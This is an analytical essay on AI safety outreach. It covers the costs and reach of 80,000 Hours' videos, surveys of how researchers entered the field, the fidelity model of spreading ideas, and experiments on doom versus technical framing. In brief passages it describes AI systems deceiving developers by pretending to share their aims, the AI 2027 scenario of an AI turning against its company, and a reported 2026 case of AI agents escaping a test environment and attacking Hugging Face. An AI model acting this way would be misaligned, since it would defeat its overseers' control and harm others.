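The best accounts of any single project come from *AI in Context*. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) gives its costs and results. The first video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, dramatises AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly within a few years. Some viewers complained that it left out important caveats. The second is about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler".

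| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $50,000 | $64,000 |
| Staff time | 450 hours | 450 hours (assumed) |
| Total cost | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Published cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Total cost ÷ hours watched | $0.11 | $0.42 |

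The published cost per hour for the second video differs by three cents from what the other figures imply, which makes no practical difference. How staff time is valued matters more. Messinger's totals imply about $110,000 for 450 hours of work on each video, while Abramovitch, using figures from 80,000 Hours, counted about $75,000 for the first video and a total of $126,000.

Luck mattered even more. The team had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. With the same average watch time, each hour watched would have cost about $20 at 50,000 views and about $68 at 15,000. An organisation deciding whether to start a channel should probably consider those figures as well as the 11 cents. After the first video, Messinger warned people to expect the next one to do less well. It drew less than a third as many views, though still far more than the team had first hoped for.

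Coefficient Giving's experience is similar. Its grantmaker writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that courses and events can do a lot of good without being outstanding, but content can't. Even a mediocre retreat introduces its guests to one another, but hardly anyone watches a mediocre video.

Messinger did not know how much an hour of watching is worth compared with an hour of reading the 80,000 Hours website. Video viewers are less likely to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention, but more of them would never have found 80,000 Hours on their own. She thought that a video hour could reasonably be worth anything from 1/3 to 1/300 of a reading hour. The equivalent of one reading hour would then cost between $0.34 and $34 for the first video and between about $1.25 and $125 for the second. Even at 1/300, she wrote, the videos compare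 well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. That may be true, but the videos' estimated value depends on the website's, and the comparison does not show how many careers an hour of reading changes.

80,000 Hours had no measure of whether its videos changed viewers' behaviour. It knew how many people watched and for how long, but little about who they were or whether they did anything afterwards. The team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but was not sure what to ask of them. When a reader asked what the videos were meant to achieve, Messinger said that finding a final measure was the team's biggest open question and that she hoped to settle it within a quarter or two.

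80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), from March, reported that the second video had passed three million views, that the video team had doubled to four people and that the next video would be about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It gave no figure for what viewers had gone on to do. It did report about 181 placements from the job board, which 80,000 Hours learned of by surveying 91 organisations. Employers can report where a new colleague came from, but nobody is in a position to report what the viewers of a YouTube video did next.

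A poll of viewers probably couldn't settle the matter either, because a video needs to produce very few researchers to justify its cost. Suppose an additional strong researcher is worth $200,000, the price at the invented workshop described earlier. A $160,000 video with 8.9 million views would then justify its cost by producing one such researcher, and even a very large poll would almost certainly miss that person. The alternative is to ask people already in the field how they got there.

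### Asking people how they came in

Several organisations have surveyed people about this, and the results depend heavily on whom they asked. The most favourable result for video comes from AI Safety Support, a group that helped newcomers enter the field. It surveyed people interested in AI safety in early 2021, and *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* later compared the answers of respondents in industry and in universities. The survey's organiser estimated in a comment on the analysis that half of the respondents came from the audience of Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety.

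She based this on when the responses arrived, not on a question about where people had heard of AI safety. The team had also spread the survey as widely as it could, so the proportion depends on who happened to see and answer it. It may reflect Miles's ability to get his viewers to fill in a form more than how people enter the field. Most respondents were not working on AI safety yet, and there is no record of how many later did. The organiser also recalled that between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed but they did not know about. If that is right, many people had heard of AI safety by 2021, perhaps from a video, without learning what to do next.

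In late 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people its advisers thought were likely to do unusually valuable longtermist work, meaning work chosen for its effect on the far future, which included AI safety. Of the 242 people invited, 217 responded. About a quarter had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas through someone they knew, and only about 2% through a podcast. Half had heard of them by age 20.

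The survey also asked what had most increased the good that respondents expected to do. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy reports that among 34 listed items, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, and books, blog posts and other content received 20–30%. Groups and discussion platforms received the rest. On a question that also let respondents credit individual people, content's share was about 15%. A few authors received far more credit than the average for content, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer each rivalled whole organisations for credit.

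Early channels have an advantage in a survey like this because Open Philanthropy's advisers could recommend only people they knew of, and becoming known to them usually took two to four years from first contact. Half of the respondents had first heard of the ideas by 2015, and Rose thinks that most of the influences in the survey date from 2015 to 2018. Suppose a blog brought ten people a year into the field from 2015 to 2025, and a video series brought fifty in 2025 alone. A survey at the end of 2025 that reached only people who had arrived at least two years earlier would count 90 for the blog and none for the videos.

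The survey also consists mainly of success stories, as Rose points out. It cannot show how many people read Yudkowsky and lost interest, or disliked what they read so much that they stayed away.

*EA Survey 2020*, a larger Rethink Priorities survey from the same year, shows how quickly the ways people first hear of effective altruism can change. It was open to anyone involved in the movement. Personal contacts were the most common first source, at 16.3%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 12.8%. Among people who got involved in 2020, 15.2% had first heard of the movement on a podcast, compared with about 3% of those who joined before 2017. About 60% of the people who named a podcast meant Sam Harris's, on which the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had appeared that year. Harris's podcast therefore seems to have caused much of the increase.

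That is probably the best evidence that a mass audience can bring people into a movement close to AI safety. But many people who joined effective altruism in 2020 never worked on AI. Recent arrivals have also had less time to leave, so an open survey tends to overcount whatever channel was popular in the past year. Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy got such different results on podcasts partly because they surveyed people who arrived at different times and partly because Open Philanthropy picked people its advisers admired. The published figures don't show how much each reason contributes.

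80,000 Hours has also surveyed its users. Staff wrote to people whom its programmes had already influenced and put a banner on its website for everyone else, so people who remembered being helped were much more likely to take part than people who had listened to a few podcast episodes and forgotten them. The survey asked how people had first heard of 80,000 Hours, but many respondents skipped the question, possibly because of a technical fault.

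Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, in which 329 people named the four greatest influences on their careers, is the most recent of these. Its list of common answers includes the writing of seven individuals: Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom, Ord and the bloggers Scott Alexander and Holden Karnofsky. Together they received 106 mentions, compared with 82 for university groups. Some respondents probably named more than one of the seven, so at most about a third of the sample named any of them.

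No YouTube channel appears in the list, although it includes items with as few as five mentions. That is hard to reconcile with the 50 people in San Francisco who all thought of Miles first. One reason for the difference is that Coefficient Giving asked for the strongest influences, and someone may remember a student group better than the video they watched at 17 that led them to it. The sample also leans towards field-building organisations, which would raise the count for courses and events. The list may undercount podcasts too, since the 66 people who named 80,000 Hours could have meant its podcast, its website or a call with an adviser.

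These surveys are too old to show the effect of recent videos, as even the newest came two years before *AI in Context* started. If a career change takes one to three years, most of the researchers the channel might have produced would not appear before 2026 to 2028. No programme seems to have published a survey from 2025 or 2026 that asks newcomers how they first heard of AI safety. BlueDot and MATS could easily add this question to their application forms, which would also cover the applicants they reject. They could then compare applications from the months before and after a video that reached millions of people.

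## What happens to the message when it reaches a mass audience

Many opponents of mass outreach care most about what newcomers think AI safety is. They expect a complicated idea to lose its caveats as it reaches a large audience, and they would rather have fewer recruits who understand it. Asking newcomers how they first heard of AI safety would show which channels bring people in, but little about what they believe the field to be.

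### The fidelity model

The best-known version of this worry comes from *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017), a post published by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups for the effective altruism movement. Vaughan argued that people who build a movement should prefer high-fidelity channels, which preserve more of an idea's detail and qualifications when someone passes it on.

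Vaughan starts with the telephone game, in which a message changes as children whisper it down a line. Written notes would preserve the message better, and a forwarded email would preserve it exactly. Effective altruism is also hard to convey accurately because it consists of many connected ideas, and a journalist has room for only a few. Readers can finish a whole article and still come away believing something that only resembles the original.

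Four things determine a channel's fidelity. Breadth is how many ideas it has room for, and depth is how much detail it allows on each. Environment is whether people in that setting are likely to change their minds. Feedback is whether the speaker can adapt the message over time. A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long private conversation does well.

Vaughan's main example is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Whether this is a good idea depends on, among other things, who would otherwise have taken the job and what else the person could do well. MacAskill needed 15 pages to explain the idea in an academic journal. After he and others gave simplified versions to the press, one headline read "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

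Vaughan feared that such headlines made people aware of effective altruism without making them like it. Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* describes people by their awareness of a movement and their inclination towards it. Someone who has heard a bad summary may be less willing to listen to a good one. Publicity can therefore win supporters now but reduce the number the movement could eventually have.

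An example with invented numbers shows how mass publicity can reduce recruitment. Suppose 1,000 students would listen to a careful explanation of AI safety, and a student club can explain it to 50 of them each year. If a fifth of those join, the club gains 10 members a year and ends up with 200 after 20 years. Now suppose a sensational article reaches all 1,000 at once, brings in 30 members immediately and puts 390 off for good. The club can still talk to the other 580, and 116 of them join over about 12 years, for a total of 146.

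But the club without the article needs more than 14 years to reach 146 members. Publicity therefore looks much worse to someone building a movement for the next fifty years than to someone who expects the important decisions about AI within ten years. At the 20% yearly discount in the Center for AI Safety's models, the article would be the better choice. If it put off fewer than 120 students, it would produce more members in the long run as well.

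Vaughan was also concerned about dilution but unsure how serious it was. If loose versions of the idea spread, a "high-impact" cause might come to mean any cause with some evidence behind it, and effective altruists would end up doing roughly what everyone else does.

The Centre for Effective Altruism responded by moving away from mass media and towards books, podcasts, academic work and events where people meet. It has largely kept this position. Its *Models of Community Building* still cites fidelity as a reason to prefer local, in-person contact and detailed research pieces over mass media, though it also encourages people to think about how to keep nuance on any platform. The Centre says that making people like an idea seems harder than making them aware of it, so it concentrates on informing people already inclined to like the idea, which is close to an argument for targeted recruitment.

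### Does low fidelity mean staying out of the media?

An idea can lose detail because the first speaker leaves things out or because the people who repeat it change it. The telephone game, which is played face to face, illustrates only the second problem. A video leaves things out, but everyone who watches it hears the same words. A student organiser who has half understood the reading can pass on mistakes in a long, friendly conversation. If each person who retells an idea drops one qualification in five, only about half survive three retellings. In-person contact therefore conveys ideas accurately mainly when someone in the room knows the subject well.

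A message can also be detailed and still reach a large audience. A three-hour podcast with a million listeners has both breadth and depth, although the speakers can't see who is confused. The Centre itself counted podcasts among the better channels in 2017. One can therefore accept that garbled ideas do harm and still reject the conclusion that organisers should avoid large audiences. On this view, the model gives a good reason to avoid short news items but a much weaker one to avoid long videos.

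One defender of social media, a campaigner who has trained more than 500 activists, agrees that Twitter is a poor place for nuance but uses it to reach people who would never open a journal article. Reading the original article corrects whatever the short post got wrong, so how much linking to it helps depends on how many people follow the link.

Other critics question whether organisers can prevent coverage by staying silent. *Revisiting EA's media policy* (Arepo, 2022) argues that if supporters avoid journalists, detractors will supply more of the coverage. In one of its examples, a journalist from *The Economist* wanted to write about a hotel in Blackpool that housed effective altruists. The hotel invited him, then turned him away at the door on a friend's advice. He wrote the article anyway, reporting that no resident was keen to talk and ending with a neighbouring hotelier's complaint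 about noise.

We can't know whether an interview would have produced a kinder article. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote in reply to Arepo that almost everyone he knew who had given such interviews in the previous ten years regretted it, because journalists had twisted their words. Others in the discussion had good experiences. One had talked to a journalist in Seattle, whose article criticised young donors for caring more about poverty abroad than about the opera. The interviewee thought she sounded foolish in it, but another reader thought it would appeal to the sort of people the movement wanted.

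The argument about silence changes the comparison, because a garbled article may do harm and still be better than the one that would have appeared without any help from the people it describes. This affects the conclusion about outreach, but not the premise that garbled coverage can do harm.

Arepo also disputes the premise that spreading a distorted version of an idea is bad, which Vaughan supported with only a few anecdotes. Peter Singer's philosophical argument for animal welfare gave rise to an animal rights movement that departed from his reasoning, and later to people who merely eat less meat. Arepo thinks both have been good for animals, even though the fidelity model would count them as distortions. Arepo adds that some critics of effective altruism understand it perfectly well and still disagree with it.

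The fidelity model's author later accepted part of this. Some misunderstandings do more harm than others, and the idea of giving effectively seemed fairly safe to spread because it is close to what most people already believe. Someone who misunderstands it might donate to a slightly worse charity.

Distorting the message is probably especially risky for AI safety. A person who hears that experts predict disaster in 2027 may stop listening if the year passes without one. Careful explanation has risks too. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was long and detailed, and it still helped inspire OpenAI, so a more faithful explanation would not have prevented that.

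### The AI 2027 video

*We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), the 80,000 Hours video on AI 2027, is a useful case because it reached millions of people and its makers tried hard to get it right. It retells a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the forecast, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to build the next, until one begins working against the company. A committee of ten then votes on whether to keep using it. In one ending they do, and humanity eventually dies out. In the other they slow down and regain control, but a handful of people end up holding most of the power.

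80,000 Hours later played the soundtrack in a podcast episode and published the transcript. Floyd opens by calling the forecast "thoroughly researched" and its lead author "very early and very right". The caveats come after both endings, when he says that events are very unlikely to unfold exactly as described and plays clips of experts who disagree. One calls the good ending a fantasy because the researchers solve the problem of controlling AI so easily. Another expects human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much longer.

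These doubts begin about three-quarters of the way through the script, and Messinger reports that the average view covered 29% of the video. Unless people skipped ahead, at most 39% of views (0.29 ÷ 0.75) lasted that long. The true share must be lower, because 39% would require everyone else to leave immediately, so most viewers heard the story without the doubts.

A critic who commented on Messinger's retrospective wanted three caveats in the foreground:

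- The forecast depends on its authors' guesses, so people who don't share or trust those guesses have no particular reason to accept it.
- According to other critics, the authors' modelling choices largely determine the forecast, whatever data they use.
- The forecast relies heavily on a graph from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and several writers dispute what the graph can show.

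The video partly covers the guesswork. Floyd calls the extinction ending the authors' best guess, and one of them explains in a clip that they chose the most plausible next step each time. But the video never mentions the model or the METR graph, so viewers learn that the research was thorough without learning what it consisted of.

The same critic objected that the video implies more agreement among experts than there is. Floyd says that none of the experts he quotes questions whether "we're headed for a wild future", and that they differ only about when. He also says it is starting to look as though no fundamental challenge remains to building AI that matches people at every mental task. The critic cites a 2025 survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, in which 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would be enough. Viewers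 should have heard that most of the researchers in that survey disagreed with Floyd, even if he turns out to be right.

The video also simplified the date. Floyd introduces the scenario as a month-by-month prediction, but another critic points out that none of the authors had 2027 as their median forecast, and that they argued only that it was a plausible year. This seems to be the video's clearest departure from the original scenario, and one sentence at the start could have prevented it. The dispute over METR's graph would take far longer to explain, and a general audience can probably do without it.

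Messinger says that colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers commented on scripts, and that the team sought advisers' sign-off as part of preparing a launch. The team sometimes reshot scenes to get a technical point across. She credits Floyd's deep understanding of the subject for the nuance she sees in the result, and reports good feedback from Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists. But an adviser reading a script is more likely to notice an error than an omission, and most of the complaints are about omissions. Messinger also lists "too speculative" among viewers' complaints and does not answer it.

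YouTube gave the team plenty of feedback about what caught people's attention. For weeks after each launch, they tested titles and thumbnails to see which ones people clicked. Comments showed them what some viewers had misunderstood, but most viewers never comment, and the team could not easily change a published video.

### A story without an argument

Matt Reardon made a different criticism, which Messinger summarises as mostly that the video did not make an argument. A story can make events vivid without giving viewers a reason to believe that one would lead to the next. The team chose a story on purpose. Messinger thinks people keep watching to find out what happens, and the team also thought a video on why AI might threaten humanity would depend more on viewers already trusting them. One reader of the launch announcement thought the opposite about trust, saying that specific predictions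 require more of it than an argument that states its assumptions.

Reardon's criticism is fair about the dates but less so about the danger. The video explains how AI that speeds up AI research could make progress accelerate, but otherwise gives little reason to think AI would improve as fast as it does in the story. It does explain why an AI system might end up with the wrong goals. Developers train these systems by rewarding behaviour, so a system that only pretends to share their aims can score as well as one that does. Floyd's team illustrates this with a job applicant who claims to love the company but mainly wants the salary. A viewer who remembered only that part would have understood one of the main problems AI safety researchers work on.

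The longer podcast episode included a challenge and caveats that were not in the video. After the soundtrack, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, told Kokotajlo that some people would find the part about Chinese spies hard to believe. He replied that his view came from conversations with security experts, that he had not surveyed everyone at the AI companies, and that opinion inside the companies was divided. The video's description does link to further reading and courses.

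### What a test would have to measure

Messinger's retrospective reports no test of what viewers understood or remembered. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys measured opinions, and people can change their minds because they have misunderstood something.

Measuring understanding would be much easier than counting the researchers a video produces. An experimenter could randomly assign people to watch the video as released, watch it with the main caveats at the start, watch an unrelated video, or read a summary by the forecast's authors. Everyone would then answer the same questions about whether the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, whether most AI researchers agree with them, and why a system that behaves well in tests might still have the wrong goals. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from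 50% to 60%.

The experimenter could repeat the questions a month later to see what people remembered. To measure what gets lost in retelling, the experimenter could also ask each participant to explain the video to a friend, who would then answer the same questions. A commenter on Arepo's post half-jokingly suggested a similar method for the press, flipping a coin for every interview request and comparing the resulting articles.

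None of this would test Vaughan's main prediction, that a crude version of an idea makes people less willing to hear a better one. To test that, the experimenter would have to invite everyone, including those who watched the unrelated video, to a free introductory course some weeks later. If people who saw the AI 2027 video signed up less often than those who saw the unrelated one, Vaughan's fear would be justified for the AI 2027 video. If they signed up more often, the remaining case against such videos would depend on their mistakes and how much harm those mistakes did.

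## Who is drawn in, and who is put off, by messages of catastrophe

A viewer might fully understand the AI 2027 video and still decide that AI safety was not for them. A message's frame, which is what it presents as the main point, can change who responds even when the facts stay the same.

Researchers cannot yet reliably tell whether a system that behaves well in tests has adopted its developers' aims. Speakers can present this problem in different ways. One who uses doom framing, which presents AI mainly as a likely cause of extinction or catastrophe, might say that companies are building something that will probably kill everyone. Another might describe a hard problem in machine learning and list experiments that could help solve it. A third might ask who should have the power to stop a company from releasing a system that nobody can check. Doom framing seems likely to attract people who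 already fear for the future and want an urgent cause. The research problem probably appeals more to people who enjoy technical puzzles, and the question about regulation to people who might otherwise have gone into law or government. These are guesses about temperament, and plenty of people would respond to all three.

How a message is framed can affect who notices it, who acts on it and who is still doing the work years later, and the same frame may work well at one stage and badly at another. In the invented example below, 10,000 students are invited to the same course, and 1,000 of them have the training for technical research. Only the invitation's description of the subject varies.

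| Number of students (all invented) | Doom framing: technical | Doom framing: others | Technical framing: technical | Technical framing: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the invitation | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Noticed it | 300 | 2,700 | 200 | 450 |
| Enrolled | 12 | 108 | 18 | 18 |
| In the field two years later | 3 | 27 | 9 | 9 |

Doom framing brings in 120 students, and technical framing brings in 36. Two years later, 30 of the doom-framing recruits work in the field, but only 3 of them have technical training. Technical framing puts 18 people in the field, 9 of them with technical training. Doom framing would therefore suit an organiser who wants high enrolment but not one who needs researchers. The two framings would produce equal numbers of researchers if 9 of the 12 technical students recruited by doom framing stayed in the field, perhaps because they took the stakes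 more seriously.

### What each side claims

Supporters of doom framing say that few people change careers for a problem that merely sounds interesting. Most of the evidence for this is autobiographical. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue against leading with extinction in public campaigns, but they write of the AI safety community that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They add that its members are probably unusual in being able to think about such warnings and still work effectively.

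The other argument for doom framing is honesty. Someone who expects a catastrophe but talks only about biased hiring software gives a false idea of what worries them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which sets out research directions for preventing extinction from AI, treats the difficulty of talking about the subject as a risk in itself. It cites a claim that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and another that such pressures can affect which problems scientists choose. If so, a field that plays down extinction risk when recruiting may end up with people who don't want to work on it.

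Critics say doom framing repels working researchers. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, experts from several disciplines disliked the stories people commonly tell about AI. One participant said the thought experiments of Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark are vivid and so easy to talk about, but not necessarily the greatest risk. *Big bang, low bar*, whose author disagrees with the critics, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. It also quotes a *Washington Post* article about elite universities, in which critics said claims about AI extinction "sound closer to a religion than research".

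These remarks show that some experts find the subject off-putting, but not how many would have considered working on it if it had been presented differently. An editor who thinks extinction is a distraction may think so however calmly the subject is raised. Machine learning researchers' ratings of particular readings on AI risk are better evidence on this point.

Warnings of catastrophe can also cause anxiety. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) quotes a post by someone who was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' warnings and panicked about dying young. Such posts cannot show how common this reaction is, because people who felt only mildly worried had less reason to write one.

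Fear can also turn into fatalism, which depends less on how large people think the risk is than on whether they think anyone can reduce it. A student who thinks good research could lower the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 25% has a reason to join the field, but one who puts the chance at 95% whatever anyone does has none. Speakers who spend an hour on the danger and a minute on possible remedies may therefore convince their audience of the danger but lose potential recruits.

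Finally, critics fear that doom framing narrows the range of problems newcomers think are worth working on. The *Washington Post* article quotes them saying that proponents of this framing obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". A newcomer who joined to stop a rogue system might see misuse by governments, or failures in ordinary software, as somebody else's job.

### What moves the general public

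The most detailed comparison of messages comes from Trippenbach and colleagues. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to demand responsible AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 American adults to learn which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or do something similar. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the strongest and weakest of four messages chosen at random.

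Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest support, while respondents more often picked messages on the other themes as the weakest, with existential risk ranked last.

Because this method forces people to choose between messages, it shows which ones they prefer but not how much any message changed them, and the theme that came last could still have moved some people. An average over the whole public is also a poor guide for a recruiter. If 95% of people find a message worthless and 5% find it compelling, it will rank below one that everybody mildly likes, but 5% of a large audience could be more recruits than the field can train.

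Age matters too, because many recruits are students. The summary of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had three messages, so a single weak one could pull down its average. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked its messages as strongest and weakest about equally often.

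Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of existential risk messages to people's tendency to avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they infer this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for AI. Their theory also leaves room for doom framing in recruitment. If only a few unusual people can think about extinction and keep working, a message that reaches them may be what the field needs, though it would be a bad choice if the field wanted thousands of ordinary good engineers.

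An earlier survey, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), suggests another way to reach such engineers. It covered more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe and identified five groups close to taking civic action on AI. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", are educated, use AI a great deal, often have technical jobs and are unusually worried that AI will replace them. A message about jobs might get their attention more easily than one about extinction. But people who fear for their jobs may want a union or a new law, and have no obvious reason to take up safety research.

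The claim that AI catastrophe is too abstract may also be getting out of date. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups from that summer, in which participants recorded their reactions to messages as they heard them. Participants needed a real example to find catastrophic risk plausible, and the escape provided one. Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face attack, then catastrophe, and finally proposals for regulation. Focus groups are small, and these did not randomly assign participants to messages, so the recommended order is still a hypothesis. It does fit the ranking from October 2025, when the most alarming claims had no such example behind them.

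The word "catastrophe" does not seem to put people off. In Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, "global catastrophic risk reduction" was relatively popular, while "longtermism" was consistently less popular than the other terms. Mentioning the reduction of a danger may be more appealing than naming the danger alone.

### Experiments on concern about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, measured how much messages changed people's views in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They wrote down their hypotheses before collecting the data. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read headlines about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT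 rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment, about the same as 28 in every 100 people moving up one point, and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale also used in the third experiment, the average rose by 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

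Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. In the third, their rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. All the groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

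This is fairly good evidence against the claim that doom framing narrows people's concerns, at least for members of the public who have just read five headlines. A single sitting can't reproduce the experience of a recruit, who may spend months in a reading group where everyone talks about the same threat. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on participants' beliefs.

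A much smaller experiment compared arguments for taking catastrophe seriously. Noah Wilson, who had taken a BlueDot course, gave each of 100 people one of four short texts and asked how it had affected them. Twenty were his friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 online. The texts were a report of experts' warnings, an explanation of why a system might pursue its goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, and a story in which humans gradually lose control. Readers spent about three minutes on average, and 79% said they had become more concerned.

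That 79% is hard to interpret because Wilson had no group that read something unrelated, and asking people whether a text has made them more concerned invites them to say yes. The story of gradual loss of control raised concern the most on average (1.88 on his scale), and the text on literal goals, the most technical of the four, raised it the least (1.24). The differences among the four texts were not statistically significant, so they don't establish that stories alarm people more than explanations do. If the true differences were as large as the observed ones, Wilson would have needed a little over 200 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting them.

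### Persuading people or gathering the convinced

The researchers in all these studies chose who read the messages, but in real outreach people decide for themselves what to read or hear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how much that can matter. In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Before and after the event, the roughly 180 people who came could answer an anonymous survey about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went on largely unimpeded.

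Kestin and Soares could match two answers from each of 89 people. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges, and 70% is the midpoint of the range above 50%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, and their average answer was 16.2% and their median 5%. The Harvard audience was therefore about 34 points above the researchers before Soares spoke, and the event added about 6. Part of the gap comes from the two and a half years between the surveys and from the wording of the question, since the researchers did not have to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Still, a talk with that title mostly drew people who were already worried. Even those who knew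 little about the subject arrived with estimates about as high as everyone else's.

Newcomers were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Estimates rose for 12 of the 31 who had heard a moderate amount and 7 of the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, but two people are too few to show that such talks put experts off. The audience of 89 also included only 13 students and 8 academics, the kinds of people a recruiter might want. The study had no control group, and one of its two investigators gave the talk. People who have just heard a speaker's case may also feel they should agree with it.

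Surveys of insiders have the same problem. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100, from any cause. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and nine people (15%) said 70% or more.

Studying the problem closely may have produced the share of very worried people at the summit, but that share could also have come about without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people join a field and 9 of them already put the risk at 70% or more. Over the next ten years, 41 of the less worried people leave for other work. The 9 are now 15% of the 59 who remain, the same share as at the summit. The share would also be 15% if all 59 had begun with low estimates and 9 had raised theirs after years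 of study. A single survey cannot distinguish these histories. Researchers would have to ask people for their estimates when they joined and again years later, including those who had left.

The invitations also affected who took part. One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organiser agreed that the event selected people concerned about existential risk, but thought many had probably answered the poll before reading the memos.

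The survey also weakens the argument that honesty calls for the strongest kind of doom framing. Fifty of the 59 leaders put the risk below 70%, so most of them would be truthful with students if they called catastrophe quite possible, but not if they called it nearly certain. Their answers also don't suggest that insiders care about only one kind of disaster. Forty-three wanted the field to put more effort into the danger of people using AI to seize power, though several of the memos had recommended this.

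### Fear in health and climate campaigns

Researchers have studied frightening messages about health for much longer than those about AI, so health campaigns offer an analogy. The University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) reports on a review in which the psychologist Dolores Albarracín and colleagues examined 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. They found that appeals to fear generally worked, and Albarracín said there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which they backfired.

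According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents of fear appeals argue that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favoured such messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thought them ineffective.

Part of the dispute is about how to judge whether frightening messages work. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds generally favourable effects on attitudes, intentions and information-seeking, with larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get the vaccine than people who saw a plain one.

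The analogy with careers is loose. Getting a tetanus shot takes an hour at a clinic, and everybody knows the vaccine exists. A speaker warning of extinction may be asking listeners for ten years of work that could fail. But a vaccine campaign has to persuade a large part of the population, whereas a recruiter can succeed with a handful of people.

Climate change is a closer match because the danger is also global and one person's effort seems tiny beside it. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* notes that about 72% of Americans believe the climate is changing but many take no action. If the same holds for AI, convincing more people of the danger may produce few recruits. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* tested whether climate messages lead to action by assigning 51,224 people in 60 countries to one of 11 interventions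 or to a passage from a literary text. Participants answered questions about their beliefs and support for policies, and could then choose to do a tedious online task, screening numbers to have trees planted.

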